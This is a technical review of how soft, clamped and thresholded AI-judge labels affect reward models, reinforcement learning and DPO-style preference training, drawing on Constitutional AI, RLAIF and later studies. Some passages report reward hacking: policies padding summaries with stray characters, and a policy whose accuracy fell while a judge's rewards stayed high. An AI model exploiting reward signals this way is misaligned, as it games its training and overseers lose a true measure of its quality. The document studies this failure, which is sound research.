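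Clamping protects the reward model more if it can memorize individual pairs. Without clamping, a memorized mistake would have a margin of up to 4.60 in the wrong direction. There is some evidence that reward models can fit very clear preferences by learning surface patterns. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that a reward model trained only on the strongest preferences quickly reached zero loss and learned such patterns, and that label smoothing reduced the effect of noisy labels. With clamped labels, a surface pattern stops lowering the loss once it produces a margin of 0.41.

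Anthropic's researchers usually trained their reward models for a single pass over the data, which leaves little opportunity to memorize pairs. Protection against wrong labels is therefore probably a weaker explanation for why clamping helped in Constitutional AI than it would be for a reward model trained for longer. Clamping also doesn't prevent the reward model from learning consistent errors, such as a preference for harsher responses, though it would learn them with a smaller margin.

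### Smaller rewards

Another possible explanation is that clamping held the policy closer to its starting model. If the margins between harmless and harmful responses shrink from 4.60 to 0.41, a fixed-weight KL penalty becomes about eleven times stronger relative to them.

In Constitutional AI, however, the total penalty was usually less than 0.1. A penalty of 0.1 is only 2% of a margin of 4.60 and 24% of a margin of 0.41, so the clamped reward would still have outweighed the penalty.

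Under a KL penalty with weight λ, the best possible policy multiplies the starting model's odds of writing response A instead of B by e^(margin/λ). Clamping reduces the margin from 4.60 to 0.41. With the λ of 0.001 used in Constitutional AI, the exponent is 4,600 without clamping and about 410 with it, so the best policy would almost never write B in either case. Lee and colleagues used a larger λ of about 0.053, which gives exponents of 87 and 7.7. An exponent of 7.7 multiplies the odds by about 2,200, so clamping would have changed the best policy more noticeably in their setup.

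Smaller rewards could also have slowed the policy's training, depending on how the software scaled its updates. Bai and colleagues used the same settings for all their runs. A policy trained on clamped labels might have looked less extreme partly because it had changed less by the time they compared it with the others. Comparing policies at the same KL divergence would show whether this happened.

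Noisy labels tend to shrink the reward model's margins, but they don't always keep a policy closer to its starting model. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, the policy trained with the noisy reward model drifted further than the one trained with the clean reward model. Random label flips also change which responses score highest, so reward size may still affect drift, but the result suggests it isn't the only factor.

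This explanation would not apply if the rewards were normalized. Some developers divide the reward model's scores by their typical spread before subtracting the KL penalty, which cancels any change in scale. Clamping would still protect against wrong labels, because that protection affects which response scores higher. Bai and colleagues reused a setup that takes the raw score as the reward, so reward size could have affected their results.

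### Less weight for the AI labels

Clamping may also have helped by giving harmlessness less influence on the reward model. Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on 182,831 AI labels for harmlessness and 135,296 human labels for helpfulness. Clamping weakened the AI labels but not the human labels, which were hard.

The table shows how this changes the balance at the start of training, assuming every pair is undecided and every AI label is close to 0 or 1 before clamping.

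| AI labels | First push per AI pair | First push per human pair | AI share of the total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclamped | 0.5 | 0.5 | 57% |
| 20–80 clamp | 0.3 | 0.5 | 45% |
| 40–60 clamp | 0.1 | 0.5 | 21% |

These shares change during training, because the push from a human label weakens as the reward model learns to predict it.

The balance matters when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, because the reward model combines both into a single score. A reply that lectures the user might do well on harmlessness and badly on helpfulness. If the AI labels have less influence, such a reply gets a lower score and training does less to encourage it. This would fit both the report of fewer extreme responses and the finding that 40–60 worked better than 20–80.

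The sizes of the margins also suggest that, without clamping, the reward model could have learned much larger differences in harmlessness than in helpfulness. If opinion splits in the same proportion on every pair, the 60% to 70% agreement between crowdworkers means that 72% to 82% of people prefer the more popular response, which corresponds to a margin of about 1.0 to 1.5. An AI label of 0.99 has a target margin three to five times as large.

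That difference would carry over into reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues trained their policies on 673,973 prompts meant to elicit harmful responses and 609,596 ordinary requests for help. If the rewards vary much more on the harmful prompts, those prompts have more influence on the policy's updates, and dividing all rewards by the same number wouldn't change this. Normalizing rewards separately for each prompt would even out the influence, but it wouldn't change how the reward model weighs helpfulness against harmlessness within a single response.

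Of the three explanations, the change in balance seems the most plausible for Constitutional AI because it doesn't depend on memorization or a strong KL penalty. It also applies under common training methods that rescale updates automatically, since those methods can cancel the effect of weakening all the labels, but not of weakening only the AI labels.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

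A developer could start with an unclamped run and a clamped run, then add three runs that each change one thing about the unclamped run:

| Change to the unclamped run | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Correct the wrong verdicts, but leave the labels close to 0 and 1 | Protection against wrong labels |
| Keep the same reward model, but shrink its rewards relative to the KL penalty | Smaller rewards |
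| Count each AI pair one-fifth as much in the reward model's loss | Less weight for the AI labels |

If one of these changes produced a policy much like the clamped one, it would support the explanation. The last two tests would need some care, because the reduction in rewards should match the change that clamping makes, and giving AI pairs less weight lowers their first push to 0.1 without capping their margins.

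A simpler experiment could remove two of the explanations. If the reward model trained only on AI labels, clamping couldn't change their balance with human labels. If the developer also normalized the rewards, their scale wouldn't matter. Any remaining benefit from clamping would then probably come from protection against wrong labels. Each version would need several runs, since differences between runs could easily hide a slight improvement.

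### When clamped labels are underconfident

If the judge is right 80% of the time, a label of 0.99 is 19 percentage points too high and a clamped label of 0.6 is 20 points too low. Clamping therefore replaces overconfidence with about as much underconfidence. The best margin would be 1.39, but the clamped label gives 0.41.

The clamped label of 0.6 is still better than the unclamped label of 0.99 by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. When 80% of the judge's verdicts are correct, the average loss is 0.93 for labels of 0.99, 0.59 for labels of 0.6, and 0.50 for the correct label of 0.8. The clamped label has a lower loss than the unclamped one if the judge is right less than about 88% of the time.

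A label of 0.6 is calibrated only if the judge is right 60% of the time. That may have been roughly true for some pairs in Constitutional AI, because the same assistant wrote both responses and many may have been similar. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's public set of human comparisons are wrong. If the AI judge had erred at that rate, the 40–60 clamp would have been almost perfectly calibrated. But people made those labels, and the paper notes that preferences often have no objective right answer.

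If the judge was right much more than 60% of the time, better calibration can't explain why the 40–60 clamp worked better than the 20–80 clamp. For example, a judge that is right 80% of the time would be calibrated with the 20–80 clamp, so the further improvement from the 40–60 clamp would have to come from something else, such as smaller rewards or less weight for harmlessness.

The judge's accuracy also varies between pairs. It might be right 95% of the time when one response is clearly harmful and 60% of the time when both are acceptable. The correct margins would be 2.94 and 0.41, but clamping gives 0.41 for both, so the reward model learns too little from the comparisons that the judge gets right most often.

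### Alternatives that keep more information

Label smoothing and temperature scaling can also bring a label of 0.99 down to about 0.6, but they change other labels differently than clamping does. The table uses a temperature of 11.3, chosen so that 0.99 becomes 0.60. The smoothing columns show the result of flipping a soft label with probability ε.

| Original label | 40–60 clamp | Smoothing, ε = 0.4 | Smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Temperature 11.3 |
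|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 0.999 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

Clamping gives the last four labels the same value. Smoothing keeps them in order but leaves almost no difference between 0.99 and 0.999. Temperature scaling best preserves the differences between extreme labels, which is useful only if those differences reflect how often the judge is right. It also moves a label of 0.62 almost to 0.5, while clamping hardly changes that label.

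A developer who samples several chains of thought should clamp each label before averaging. Suppose four chains give A a label of 0.99 and one gives it 0.01. Clamping first gives four labels of 0.60 and one of 0.40, which average 0.56. If all five chains give A 0.99, the average after clamping is 0.60, so the two cases remain distinct. Averaging first gives 0.79 for the split case and 0.99 for the unanimous one, and clamping then turns both into 0.60.

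Clamping's main practical advantage is that it needs no trusted labels. Temperature scaling needs some, though perhaps not many. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge's probability that an answer was correct as the reward for training a model. On hard problems, the judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The paper suggests recalibrating the judge on about a hundred labeled answers to hard problems. On the full training set, the same judge was slightly underconfident. Clamping would have pulled its probabilities toward 0.5 in both cases, while recalibration can move them in either direction.

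### Later uses

There doesn't seem to be a published replication of Anthropic's comparison. The company's follow-up, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), went back to a pretrained feedback model that answered without reasoning. It used the model's normalized probabilities as labels and describes no clamping. This fits the original purpose of clamping, which was to correct labels that reasoning had made too extreme.

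*Reverse Constitutional AI* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a red-teaming study, found that a 40–60 percent clamp raised the coherence of a policy's text from 2.82 to 3.24 on a five-point scale. But the study clamped the reward model's predictions instead of its labels, so the result doesn't replicate Anthropic's.

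## Do soft labels lead to better policies after reinforcement learning?

Soft labels probably help in some settings, but there is little evidence. Only one published experiment seems to have trained policies on both soft and hard versions of an AI judge's preferences, and its write-up gives no scores. The closest measurements come from experiments that use the judge's verdict directly as the reward, without a reward model. In one of these, probabilities beat binary verdicts in four of six comparisons on exam questions from many subjects, but made little difference in mathematics.

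### Anthropic's comparison

When the feedback model answered without reasoning, Bai and colleagues found that soft labels "led to much better results than hard labels", but they give no figures for the hard-label version. They list this remark with the clamping results among their qualitative impressions, so "much better" probably describes how the policies' responses read to them.

Bai and colleagues had an assistant criticize and rewrite its own harmful answers according to the principles, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites. The fine-tuned model wrote the response pairs that the feedback model compared, and reinforcement learning also started from it. All the runs shared the same settings, so the hard-label run presumably differed from the soft-label run only in its labels. The paper doesn't specify whether the 0s and 1s came from thresholding or sampling, although thresholding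 seems more likely.

To evaluate the main policies, crowdworkers chatted with two models at once and picked the better response at each turn. The team used 10,274 comparisons of helpfulness and 8,135 of harmlessness to calculate Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, for 24 snapshots of its models. The soft-label policies were significantly more harmless than policies trained only on human feedback. The published scores don't include any hard-label policies.

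The scores do include a policy trained on clamped labels from a feedback model that reasoned first. It was slightly less helpful and slightly more harmless than the soft-label policy. Clamped labels carry about the same information as hard labels but set a much smaller margin. The similar results suggest that hard labels may have done badly because they were extreme, and that the finer gradations in soft labels added little. But the feedback model also changed between these two runs, and reasoning made it better at picking the preferred response, which could have made up for the detail lost to clamping.

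Like clamping, soft labels also changed the balance between AI and human labels in the reward model's training data. Suppose the soft labels gave the winner an average probability of 0.75. At the start of training, the gradient from each AI-labeled pair would then have a magnitude of 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the AI labels' share of the total would fall from 57% to 40%. Hard labels may therefore have done worse partly because they gave harmlessness too much weight relative to helpfulness.

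### Soft AI labels against hard human labels

Lee and colleagues trained all their reward models for AI feedback on soft labels. They compared the resulting policies with policies trained on hard labels from humans and with a supervised baseline without reinforcement learning. Human raters ranked the summaries and helpful replies, and marked each reply to a provocative prompt as harmless or harmful.

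| Result | AI feedback, soft labels | Human feedback, hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless replies | 88% | 76% |
| The same, corrected for length | 91% | 78% |

The baseline's replies were harmless 64% of the time. In direct comparisons with the policy trained on human feedback, raters preferred the summaries of the policy trained on AI feedback 50% of the time and its helpful replies 52% of the time. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split.

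The length correction matters most for summaries. Summaries from the two trained policies averaged 164 and 161 characters, compared with 132 for the baseline, and raters may favor longer ones. To correct for this, Lee and colleagues fitted a model that predicts the raters' choice from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used its prediction for summaries of equal length.

These results show that soft AI labels can train a policy about as well as hard human labels, or better, but they don't isolate the effect of softness because the source of the labels also changed. On summaries, the reward model trained on AI labels agreed with held-out human choices 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels. Softness might have made up for less accurate labels. A policy trained on thresholded labels from the same judge could have tested this, but the study didn't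 include one.

### A less accurate reward model and a better policy

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained two summarization policies on labels from the same judge, using a different prompt for each. In one prompt, they only asked which summary was better. In the other, they defined coherence, accuracy and coverage, and had the judge explain its choice before giving a verdict.

| Prompt for the judge | Judge's agreement with people | Reward model's accuracy | Summaries preferred in a direct comparison |
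|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, no reasoning | 76.1% | 77.9% | 41% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% | 59% |

After correction for length, raters preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 55% of the time. The reward model that trained this policy was nearly four percentage points less accurate than the one that trained the other policy.

We can't tell from a reward model's accuracy whether soft or hard labels train a better policy. Accuracy measures how often the reward model gives the better response a higher score, but not how much higher. Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, so two reward models with the same accuracy can produce different policies.

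The kinds of mistakes a reward model makes also matter, because a policy can learn to exploit consistent ones. If a reward model ranks 78 of 100 test pairs correctly, but all 22 mistakes favor summaries that end with a question, the policy can raise its reward by ending every summary with a question. A reward model that ranks only 74 pairs correctly could be safer if its mistakes follow no pattern. Lee and colleagues saw a mild case of such exploitation when their trained policies often added stray full stops or spaces to the end of summaries. The researchers suspected reward hacking and removed the extra characters before raters saw the summaries.

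The comparison is also weak evidence for soft labels. Reasoning usually pushes a judge's probabilities toward 0 and 1, so the better policy probably learned from the more extreme labels, though Lee and colleagues don't report how either set was distributed. The detailed instructions may have mattered more than the reasoning, and with one policy per prompt, some of the difference could be due to chance.

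Accuracy and policy quality were also only loosely linked in another of their experiments. When the smallest PaLM 2 model provided the labels, the reward model was only 66.4% accurate. Raters still preferred the resulting policy's summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% when the largest model provided the labels. Both figures were 59% after correcting for summary length.

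### Expected scores as rewards

In the variant of their method that needs no reward model, Lee and colleagues rewarded the policy with the judge's expected score, which is the average of the ratings from 1 to 10, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. Suppose the judge assigns one summary a 7 with probability 0.4 and an 8 with probability 0.6, for an expected score of 7.6. It assigns another an 8 with probability 0.9 and a 9 with probability 0.1, for an expected score of 8.1. The most likely rating is 8 for both, so using that rating as the reward would give both summaries the same reward.

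With the smallest PaLM 2 model as the judge, this method beat the supervised baseline on 74% of summaries, compared with 68% when the same judge's preferences were used to train a reward model first. In a direct comparison, raters preferred the expected-score policy 60% of the time, or 56% after correction for length. On helpful dialogue, where the judge and the starting policy were the same model, the method beat the baseline 66% of the time.

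The researchers suggest two reasons for the gain. Training a reward model can lose some of the judge's information, and the reward model becomes outdated as the policy's responses drift away from those the reward model was trained on. Neither reason depends on graded scores, so the experiment would need another policy, rewarded with the judge's most likely rating, to show what the averaging added.

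### The same judge's verdict in binary and graded form

The format of the judge's output matters more directly when there is no reward model. A reward model turns even hard labels into continuous scores, but a binary verdict used as the reward can only be 0 or 1. Many recent methods sample several responses to each prompt and reinforce those with above-average rewards. If a judge gives four responses probabilities of 0.55, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95 of being good, the average is 0.75, so training favors the last two. Thresholding at 0.5 gives all four a reward of 1, and the policy learns nothing from them. Thresholding also exaggerates small differences near the cutoff, turning probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 into rewards of 0 and 1.

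Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, tested hard and soft labels from the same judges. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics and on college exam questions from at least 48 subjects. The judge compared the policy's final answer with a reference answer written by an expert. The reward was either the judge's binary verdict on whether the answers matched or the probability it assigned to a match. They used two judges, Qwen2.5-72B and a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate it, with three related reinforcement learning algorithms. The table shows the policies' accuracy.

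| Algorithm and judge | Many subjects: binary | Many subjects: probability | Mathematics: binary | Mathematics: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, 72B | 26.6% | 30.3% | 62.7% | 62.3% |
| REINFORCE, 7B | 27.3% | 31.2% | 62.5% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, 72B | 28.4% | 30.6% | 61.6% | 62.4% |
| RLOO, 7B | 28.1% | 30.0% | 63.0% | 62.9% |
| REINFORCE++, 72B | 30.3% | 28.8% | 61.6% | 61.2% |
| REINFORCE++, 7B | 29.1% | 29.0% | 62.0% | 61.3% |

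On the mixed subjects, probabilities raised accuracy by about two to four percentage points with REINFORCE and RLOO. With REINFORCE++, they made no difference for one judge and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points for the other. The test had 6,000 questions, so the random choice of questions would usually change these differences by less than a point. Variation between training runs could be larger, and the table has only one run for each combination.

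The choice of algorithm mattered about as much as the type of reward. With the 72-billion-parameter judge, REINFORCE with binary verdicts reached 26.6% accuracy. Switching to REINFORCE++ raised accuracy to 30.3%, as did keeping REINFORCE and replacing the binary verdicts with probabilities.

In mathematics, soft and hard labels always produced results within a point of each other. Su and colleagues suggest that the judge gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 when checking whether a mathematical answer matched the reference, so its soft labels were nearly the same as hard ones. Answers in the other subjects varied more in form, so the judge gave more of them intermediate probabilities.

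The gains on mixed subjects might come from lower noise in the soft rewards. They can't come from the size of the rewards, because the researchers rescaled the rewards in each batch to the same average and spread. The paper defines the binary verdict as a random draw from the judge's probabilities, like a sampled hard label. If the draw used those probabilities unchanged, a response would get the same average reward in both formats, and the binary version would only be noisier. If the judge nearly always gave its most likely verdict, the binary version would be closer to thresholding.

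Graded rewards can also do worse than binary ones. Su and colleagues tried scoring each answer by its word overlap with the reference. On the mixed subjects with RLOO, this gave 16.6% accuracy, compared with 15.0% for the untrained model and 26.3% for a binary rule that checked whether the reference appeared in the answer. The researchers suggest that extra words lowered the overlap scores of correct answers, so the graded reward partly measured wording.

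This experiment is the best available measurement of how much thresholding or sampling a judge's output harms a policy, but it differs from preference labeling in important ways. The judge compared one response with a known answer, and the policy was trained directly on its probabilities. The equivalent experiment for preferences would train one reward model on soft labels and another on thresholded versions of them, then compare the resulting policies. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment of this kind with scores.

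### When binary verdicts train the better policy

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where binary verdicts did better than probabilities. The judges checked answers to science questions against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the answer met. Most were probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal state and return a probability for each criterion. Another judge wrote out a yes or no.

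The researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy with each judge and had GPT-4o score the results. They also measured how well each judge matched GPT-4o's verdicts on a fixed set of answers, using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria.

| Judge | Match with GPT-4o (macro-F1) | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, 0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 |
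| Probe, 4B | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8B | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Written yes or no, 8B | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The policy scored 0.232 before training, and training with any of the judges raised that score, though the most accurate judge produced the worst of the trained policies. At 8 billion parameters, binary verdicts from the written judge led to a better policy than the probe's probabilities, even though the probe matched GPT-4o far more often.

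Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave saturated rewards. Their training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each response with others to the same question. If the judge gives every response in a group nearly the same high reward, GRPO gets little training signal, however accurate the judge is on a fixed test. A probability can therefore be as uninformative as a binary verdict when it barely differs between responses.

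This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thresholding, because the two 8-billion-parameter judges reached their verdicts in different ways and often disagreed. The binary verdicts also produced graded rewards, since each question had between 6 and 11 criteria. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls such rewards "soft". In its method, an answer that meets five of eight equally weighted criteria gets a reward of 0.625. This reward measures the share of criteria met, not how sure the judge was of each yes-or-no verdict.

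### Does better calibration improve the policy?

A judge's probabilities may help a policy more if they are accurate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 competition mathematics problems with GRPO. Every run used the same settings and differed only in its reward:

- The calibrated reward came from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with an extra output layer, trained to choose between options. It gave the probability that the policy's final answer was correct.
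- The token-probability reward came from the same underlying model without that layer or training. It got the same question and read the answer from the next-token probabilities.
- The answer key gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- The random reward was 0 or 1 with equal probability.

Neither judge saw the reference answers. The researchers averaged each judge's outputs over two orders of the answer options and applied Platt scaling, fitted on 1,024 labeled answers from other language models. They tested each policy on the 500 problems in MATH500, with four attempts at each. They measured each judge's expected calibration error (ECE) on the 25,600 answers that the policy wrote during training.

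| Reward | MATH500 accuracy | ECE during training |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.2% | – |
| Random | 72.8% | – |
| Token probability | 75.5% | 0.141 |
| Calibrated probability | 76.8% | 0.074 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | – |

The random reward is an important control because earlier research found that some Qwen models improve even when their rewards are meaningless. Here it raised accuracy by 0.65 points, which was not statistically significant, while the calibrated reward raised it by 4.65 points. Most of the improvement from the calibrated reward must therefore have come from the information it contained.

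The experiment doesn't show that better calibration produced a better policy. The policy trained with the calibrated reward finished 1.3 points ahead of the one trained with the token-probability reward, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to +3.1. Halfway through training, it was 0.9 points behind. Two tests of the same saved policy differed by almost a point, and each reward had only one training run.

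The difference may be small partly because some calibration errors don't affect GRPO updates. If a judge underrates all eight answers to a problem by 0.1, their average also falls by 0.1, and the update stays the same. Only errors that change the differences between scores for the same problem affect the update. In 57% of the groups, the eight answers were either all right or all wrong, so there was no difference in correctness for either judge to detect. When exactly one answer was right, the calibrated judge ranked it first 59% of the time and the token-probability judge 52%.

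*Calibrated Decision Rewards* doesn't compare soft rewards with thresholded ones, because both judges supplied probabilities. The only informative hard reward was the answer key, which did as well as the calibrated probabilities, so an accurate binary reward can evidently train a good policy. A thresholded judge would make mistakes that an answer key doesn't, and the experiment doesn't measure how much those mistakes would harm the policy.

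A second experiment hints at what thresholding might do on difficult problems. The researchers trained the policy for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that it usually got wrong, with a reward that combined the judge's probability with partial credit for steps before the first error. The average reward was 0.73 for correct answers and 0.41 for wrong ones, a difference of 0.32. With a cutoff of 0.5, the judge would have accepted 65% of the correct answers and about 10% of the wrong ones, so the average thresholded verdicts would have differed by 0.55.

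A larger average gap would not necessarily have helped. Thresholding would have given 35% of the correct answers no reward and removed the partial credit that partly explains the narrower gap. With the graded reward, the policy reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the same problems with the answer key. That difference was also too small to distinguish from chance.

### Graded rewards and reward hacking

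A policy can still exploit the judge when its reward is a probability. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked a judge whether a mathematical solution was correct and used the probability of "yes" as the reward, with very low values set to zero. In one run, the accuracy of a 350-million-parameter policy trained only on this reward fell sharply while its rewards stayed high. Adding problems with known answers prevented this.

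When training was stable, the judge's probabilities worked reasonably well as rewards. A 125-million-parameter policy trained with these rewards on about 385,000 questions without verified answers scored 33.1% on school mathematics. The same policy scored 30.5% when trained with an answer key on 7,356 questions, and 36.0% when trained on the larger set with a hard reward based on GPT-4's answers. Shen and colleagues argue that probabilities carry more detail about the quality of reasoning than a binary reward, but they don't report a run that uses a threshold to turn the same judge's probabilities into binary rewards.

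Softer training labels for a reward model don't reliably prevent reward hacking either. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) tested reward models trained with label smoothing. As the policy's score on the smoothed reward model rose, its score on a separate reward model, which stood in for true quality, fell rapidly. The same happened without training the policy, when the smoothed model was used to pick the best of several responses. In both tests, the smoothed model did worse than the other reward models in the comparison.

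Label smoothing softens the labels on easy and difficult pairs equally, so it doesn't show which pairs are close, as a judge's own probabilities might. But it does shrink the target margins, as clamping does, so its failure here suggests that smaller margins alone are not enough to protect a policy from reward hacking.

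## Do soft labels help when the policy is trained directly on preferences?

Soft labels can help in direct training, depending on how they enter the loss. In the main published comparison, policies trained with the judge's probability as a weight beat policies trained on thresholded labels by about two percentage points. Policies trained with the probability as a target usually did worse than either. Other experiments suggest that using the probability as a target can also work if developers tune its scale.

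### From a label to a policy update

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert calls it a breakthrough in making this kind of research accessible.

The method reverses the earlier result that, under a KL penalty of weight β (called λ in earlier sections), the best policy multiplies the starting odds of writing response A instead of B by e^(margin/β). If we know how far a policy has moved those odds, we can therefore work out the reward margin that would justify the move. Write u for the log-ratio, the change in the log-odds of writing A instead of B:

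u = ln(π(A)/π(B)) − ln(π₀(A)/π₀(B))

Here π is the policy's probability of a response and π₀ is the starting model's. DPO treats βu as the reward margin and puts it into the usual loss for a hard label:

L = −ln σ(βu)

Direct preference training applies the label to the policy itself, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Training on a hard label keeps increasing u without limit, as it does a reward model's margin.

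### A soft label as a target or as a weight

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses the soft label p as a target:

L = −p ln σ(βu) − (1 − p) ln σ(−βu)

This is the cross-entropy loss for soft labels with βu as the margin, so training stops when u reaches the log-odds of the label divided by β. With p = 0.62 and β = 0.1, that is 0.49 / 0.1 = 4.9, which makes the policy's odds of writing A instead of B about 134 times what they were at the start. Spread over a response of a hundred tokens, this is a small change to each token.

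Geometric DPO (GDPO) uses the label as a weight. Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, replace the probability of the winner with a weighted geometric average, π(A)^p × π(B)^(1−p), and swap the exponents for the loser. When we take the logarithm of the ratio, most of this cancels and leaves the original log-ratio multiplied by 2p − 1:

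L = −ln σ(β(2p − 1)u)

For p = 0.62 the weight is 0.24. A label of 1 has a weight of 1, which gives ordinary DPO, and a label of 0.5 has a weight of 0.

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes u up at different points in training, with β = 0.1. It omits a factor of β common to all three losses. A negative number means that the loss pushes u back down.

| Log-ratio u | DPO, hard label | cDPO, p = 0.62 | GDPO, p = 0.62 |
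|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 4.9 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.12 | −0.26 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.01 | −0.37 | 0.06 |

cDPO and GDPO begin with exactly the same push, about a quarter of DPO's. They separate as the policy moves. cDPO stops at 4.9 and resists any further change, while GDPO has no finite stopping point. Beyond a log-ratio of about 24, GDPO even pushes harder than DPO, because the small weight also delays the point at which the loss flattens out.

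cDPO and GDPO also treat ties differently. If p = 0.5, cDPO pulls the pair back to its starting odds whenever training on other pairs has moved it, while under GDPO the pair has no effect on training.

### The comparison with PaLM 2 labels

Furuta and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on labels from the much larger PaLM 2-L. They took the soft labels from the probabilities of the answer tokens, averaged over both orders of the responses. For DPO, they thresholded the same probabilities to get hard labels, so both kinds of label came from one judge and always agreed on the winner. Reward models lack this kind of controlled comparison.

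They used four tasks: summaries of Reddit posts, Anthropic's helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue datasets, and Plasma Plan, in which the model lists the steps towards an everyday goal such as seeing a movie. For most experiments, they built new pairs by pairing the preferred response from the original data, or a human-written plan, with a response from PaLM 2-L. These pairs were more closely matched and produced more labels between 0.7 and 0.9. They also made two versions of Plasma Plan with different mixes of labels. Skewed left out every pair with a label of 0.8 or above, and Stairs had more pairs with lower-confidence labels.

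PaLM 2-L then judged the trained policies' responses against its own. The table gives the share of comparisons that each policy won.

| Data | Before preference training | DPO | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma Plan | 47.7% | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plasma Plan, Skewed | 47.7% | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |
| Plasma Plan, Stairs | 47.7% | 82.8% | 73.2% | 84.3% |
| Helpful dialogue | 62.6% | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
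| Harmless dialogue | 62.8% | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Reddit summaries | 16.2% | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |

GDPO came first on all six data sets, beating DPO by 1.5 to 2.7 points. Plasma Plan has only 861 test prompts, so a two-point gap there could be chance, but chance is a poor explanation for a lead on all six. cDPO lost most where moderate labels were most common. Against plans written by GPT-4, which are harder to beat, the Plasma Plan policy trained with DPO won 66.2% of the time, compared with 35.7% for cDPO and 72.4% for GDPO. The three methods ranked in the same order on all three versions of Plasma Plan when the researchers trained Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters.

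Soft targets did better in a few cases. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a related method, uses squared error to train the log-ratio towards a fixed finite value. Its conservative form, cIPO, multiplies that value by 2p − 1. cIPO beat IPO on harmless dialogue (81.9% against 80.4%) and on the Skewed plans (52.4% against 47.6%), and lost by 0.7 to 2.3 points on the other four sets. IPO's target is already finite and a softer label only lowers that value, which may be why cIPO never fell as far behind as cDPO did. A form of IPO that used the label as a weight beat both on every set.

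cDPO also beat DPO when Furuta and colleagues trained one policy on helpful and harmless dialogue together, by 1.2 points on helpfulness and 2.1 on harmlessness. GDPO led again, by a further 1.3 or 1.4 points. The two data sets often pull in opposite directions, since one rewards detailed answers and the other short refusals. Hard labels push without limit on both sides of such a conflict.

The evidence that GDPO protects against wrong labels is less convincing. With 30% of the labels flipped, its win rate on Plasma Plan was 81.1%, compared with 79.6% for DPO and 70.6% for cDPO. But GDPO's win rate was 4.4 points lower than with clean labels, a slightly larger drop than DPO's 3.6 points.

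### Better at classifying, worse at writing

A DPO policy can also serve as a reward model, because βu gives a margin for any pair. Furuta and colleagues tested how often each policy's margin favored the response that PaLM 2-L preferred. All three policies did well on pairs that resembled the training data, where DPO's accuracy was 94.0%. DPO's accuracy fell to 61.6% when plans from PaLM 2-L were paired with plans from GPT-4, and to 66.3% when they were paired with plans from GPT-3.5. cDPO was the most accurate on average, although it produced the worst plans.

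Their explanation is that fitting preferences and generating text are different goals. cDPO learns margins that match the labels, so it stays close to the true distribution of preferences. But the policies in these tests generated text with greedy decoding, so if the most likely response is mediocre, a policy that models the preferences accurately can still produce it every time.

The researchers illustrate this with a simulated choice among 100 actions, whose rewards follow a straight line. The training data have two peaks, at the 20th and 70th actions, one of them in a region of low reward. They train a reward function with each loss, then multiply the data distribution by e^(reward) to get a policy. The cDPO policy fits the data accurately and has its highest peak in the low-reward region. The DPO and GDPO policies put more probability on actions with high rewards.

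The simulation supports the explanation only for a fixed β, as a smaller example shows. Suppose a weak action is five times as common in the data as a better one, and people prefer the better one 73% of the time, a margin of 1. With β = 1, as in the simulation, the accurate policy has odds of e¹ / 5 = 0.54 for the better action, so greedy decoding picks the weak one. If overconfident training doubles the margin to 2, the odds become e² / 5 = 1.5 and greedy decoding picks the better action.

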